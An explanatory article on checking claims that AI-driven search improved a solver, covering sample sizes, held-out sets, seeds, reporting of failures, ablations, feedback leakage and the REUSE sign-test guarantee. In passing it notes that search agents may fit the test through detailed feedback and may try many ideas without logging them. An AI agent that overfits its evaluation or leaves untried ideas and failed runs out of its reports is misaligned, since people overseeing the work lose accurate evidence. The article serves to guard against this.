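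For running times, d in the formula becomes the variance of the difference between the two solvers' times on the same instance. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) recommends choosing in advance the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1,000 seconds, detecting an average gain of 200 seconds takes about 200 instances, and detecting 100 seconds takes about 800. *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* (2019) favours separate paired tests over one joint test for comparing several algorithms, because the paired tests need fewer assumptions.

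Very small held-out sets can detect little except a collapse in performance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving AI agents whose held-out sets mostly had four to eight cases, so each case could change the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. On its largest set of tasks, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 development cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The paper presents this as good evidence that the improvement generalises, but the held-out gain is a net two cases. Even if two cases were gained and none lost, the p-value would be 0.5.

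### Repeat over seeds and machines

Eggensperger and colleagues recommend running each test instance with several seeds, particularly when there are few instances. The solver should also be tested on the type of machine where people will use it. Running five seeds on each of two machines takes ten times as much processor time as running one seed on one machine. For 400 instances with a 5,000-second limit per run, that is up to about 5,600 processor hours per solver.

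To check a claim about the search system, and not just the solver it produced, someone has to repeat the whole search. *Evolution or Illusion?* finds that a few lucky seeds determined the best scores in its comparison, so it also shows the results without each method's best run, or without its best two on one task. A method that loses its lead when those runs are removed is not reliably better.

### Report the attempts, the failures and the cost

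Readers can correct for selection only if they know how many candidates the developers tried. Green and colleagues report more than 5,700 solvers, 1.8 million solver runs and about $25,000 worth of language-model use. Lv and colleagues recorded full evaluations separately from partial tests, failed evaluations and runs that ended early.

Keeping a record of the ideas tested takes little effort, but an agent may test many informally without logging them. Leaving crashes, timeouts and runs that exceed the memory limit out of the results can make an unreliable solver look better, because such a solver tends to fail on the hardest instances.

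### Remove parts one at a time

Once the previous checks have shown that a gain is real, an *ablation study* can show where it comes from. A new solver may contain ten changes, only one of which helps. Researchers remove or reverse one change at a time, keep everything else the same, including the budget, and measure how much worse the solver performs.

*MuEvo* (2026) tests a system in which a language model develops several heuristics that work together. In one experiment, the full system's solutions were about 5.9% worse than the reference values. Removing any one of three parts of the search raised this gap to between 10.0% and 12.8%. This suggests that all three parts matter. The three increases add up to about 17 percentage points, but removing all three parts together would not necessarily widen the gap by that much, because the parts may depend on one another.

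Removing ten changes one at a time means testing ten extra solvers, or running ten extra searches if the changes are to the search system. Each comparison is also noisy, so a part that seems useless may have an effect too small to detect. Two parts that do the same job can both look useless, because each makes up for the absence of the other. Removing them together would reveal this.

### How much feedback should the search get?

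Detailed feedback makes a search more effective but also makes it easier to fit the test. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on AI-driven research into computer systems, advises giving enough detail to guide the next change without causing overfitting. It helps to show the agent full logs from one set of instances but only a decision to accept or reject from a second set. Similarly, in *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026), the tuning process can read the solver's logs from development instances but not from test instances. However, reserving instances for testing leaves fewer to learn from.

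Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, turn accept-or-reject feedback into a formal guarantee. Their method, REUSE, compares each candidate with the current version using a one-sided sign test, and the search learns only which candidate, if any, it accepted. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, each comparison may use this much of the total permitted error α:

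$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

The binomial coefficient and the powers of K count the candidates in the current round and all the ways the earlier decisions could have gone. If the test instances are independent draws from the population of interest, then with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change in the whole search is a real improvement.

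The required evidence grows quickly as the search continues. Suppose α is 0.05, each round has three candidates, and the search reaches round 10 after two acceptances. Then δ is about 0.00000004. If half of δ is assigned to the sign test, a candidate with no losses needs at least 26 gains to pass. Finch's result of 21 gains and 8 losses would not pass even in the first round.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE by having a small language model improve a program that classifies forest cover. Each search had 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round. They ran 30 searches that reused the same 2,000 test examples and simply accepted the best-scoring candidate whenever it beat the current version. Of about 390 accepted changes, 75 did not improve the program's results on separate data. REUSE accepted about 95 changes, and all of them improved results on that data.

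The final programs were about equally good, however, with average gains of 7.04 percentage points for simple selection and 7.02 for REUSE. In this experiment, the strict test made the individual improvements more trustworthy but did not improve the end result. Both searches received feedback from a separate set of 20,000 development examples. REUSE might slow the search much more if there were too few examples for a second set.

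### What if the user has only one kind of problem?

A company that uses a solver only to verify chips has no reason to care if the solver gets worse at timetables. For that company, a specialised gain is real if it holds on new chip-verification instances, even if it fails a family split. The company still needs the other checks, and it should repeat the held-out test when its chips or software change.

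Specialising can also be quick and cheap. Green and colleagues' agents took an average of one and a half hours and $37 to produce a specialised solver. If that solver takes 20 seconds per instance instead of 100, it saves more time than it took to produce after solving 68 instances one after another.

The number can be much higher in practice, because many instances are easy and not every specialised solver is faster. Green and colleagues simulated the choice between building a specialised solver and using existing ones for different workloads and machines. With more than 2,000 instances to solve, specialising was better for most families on every machine size they tried. Existing solvers were usually better for small workloads.

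A general-purpose solver can take over when a specialised solver returns "unknown", and a proof checker can catch the specialised solver's wrong answers. The final test is to run the specialised solver in the user's own system, because specialised solvers that beat competition winners often failed to beat the methods already built into real tools.
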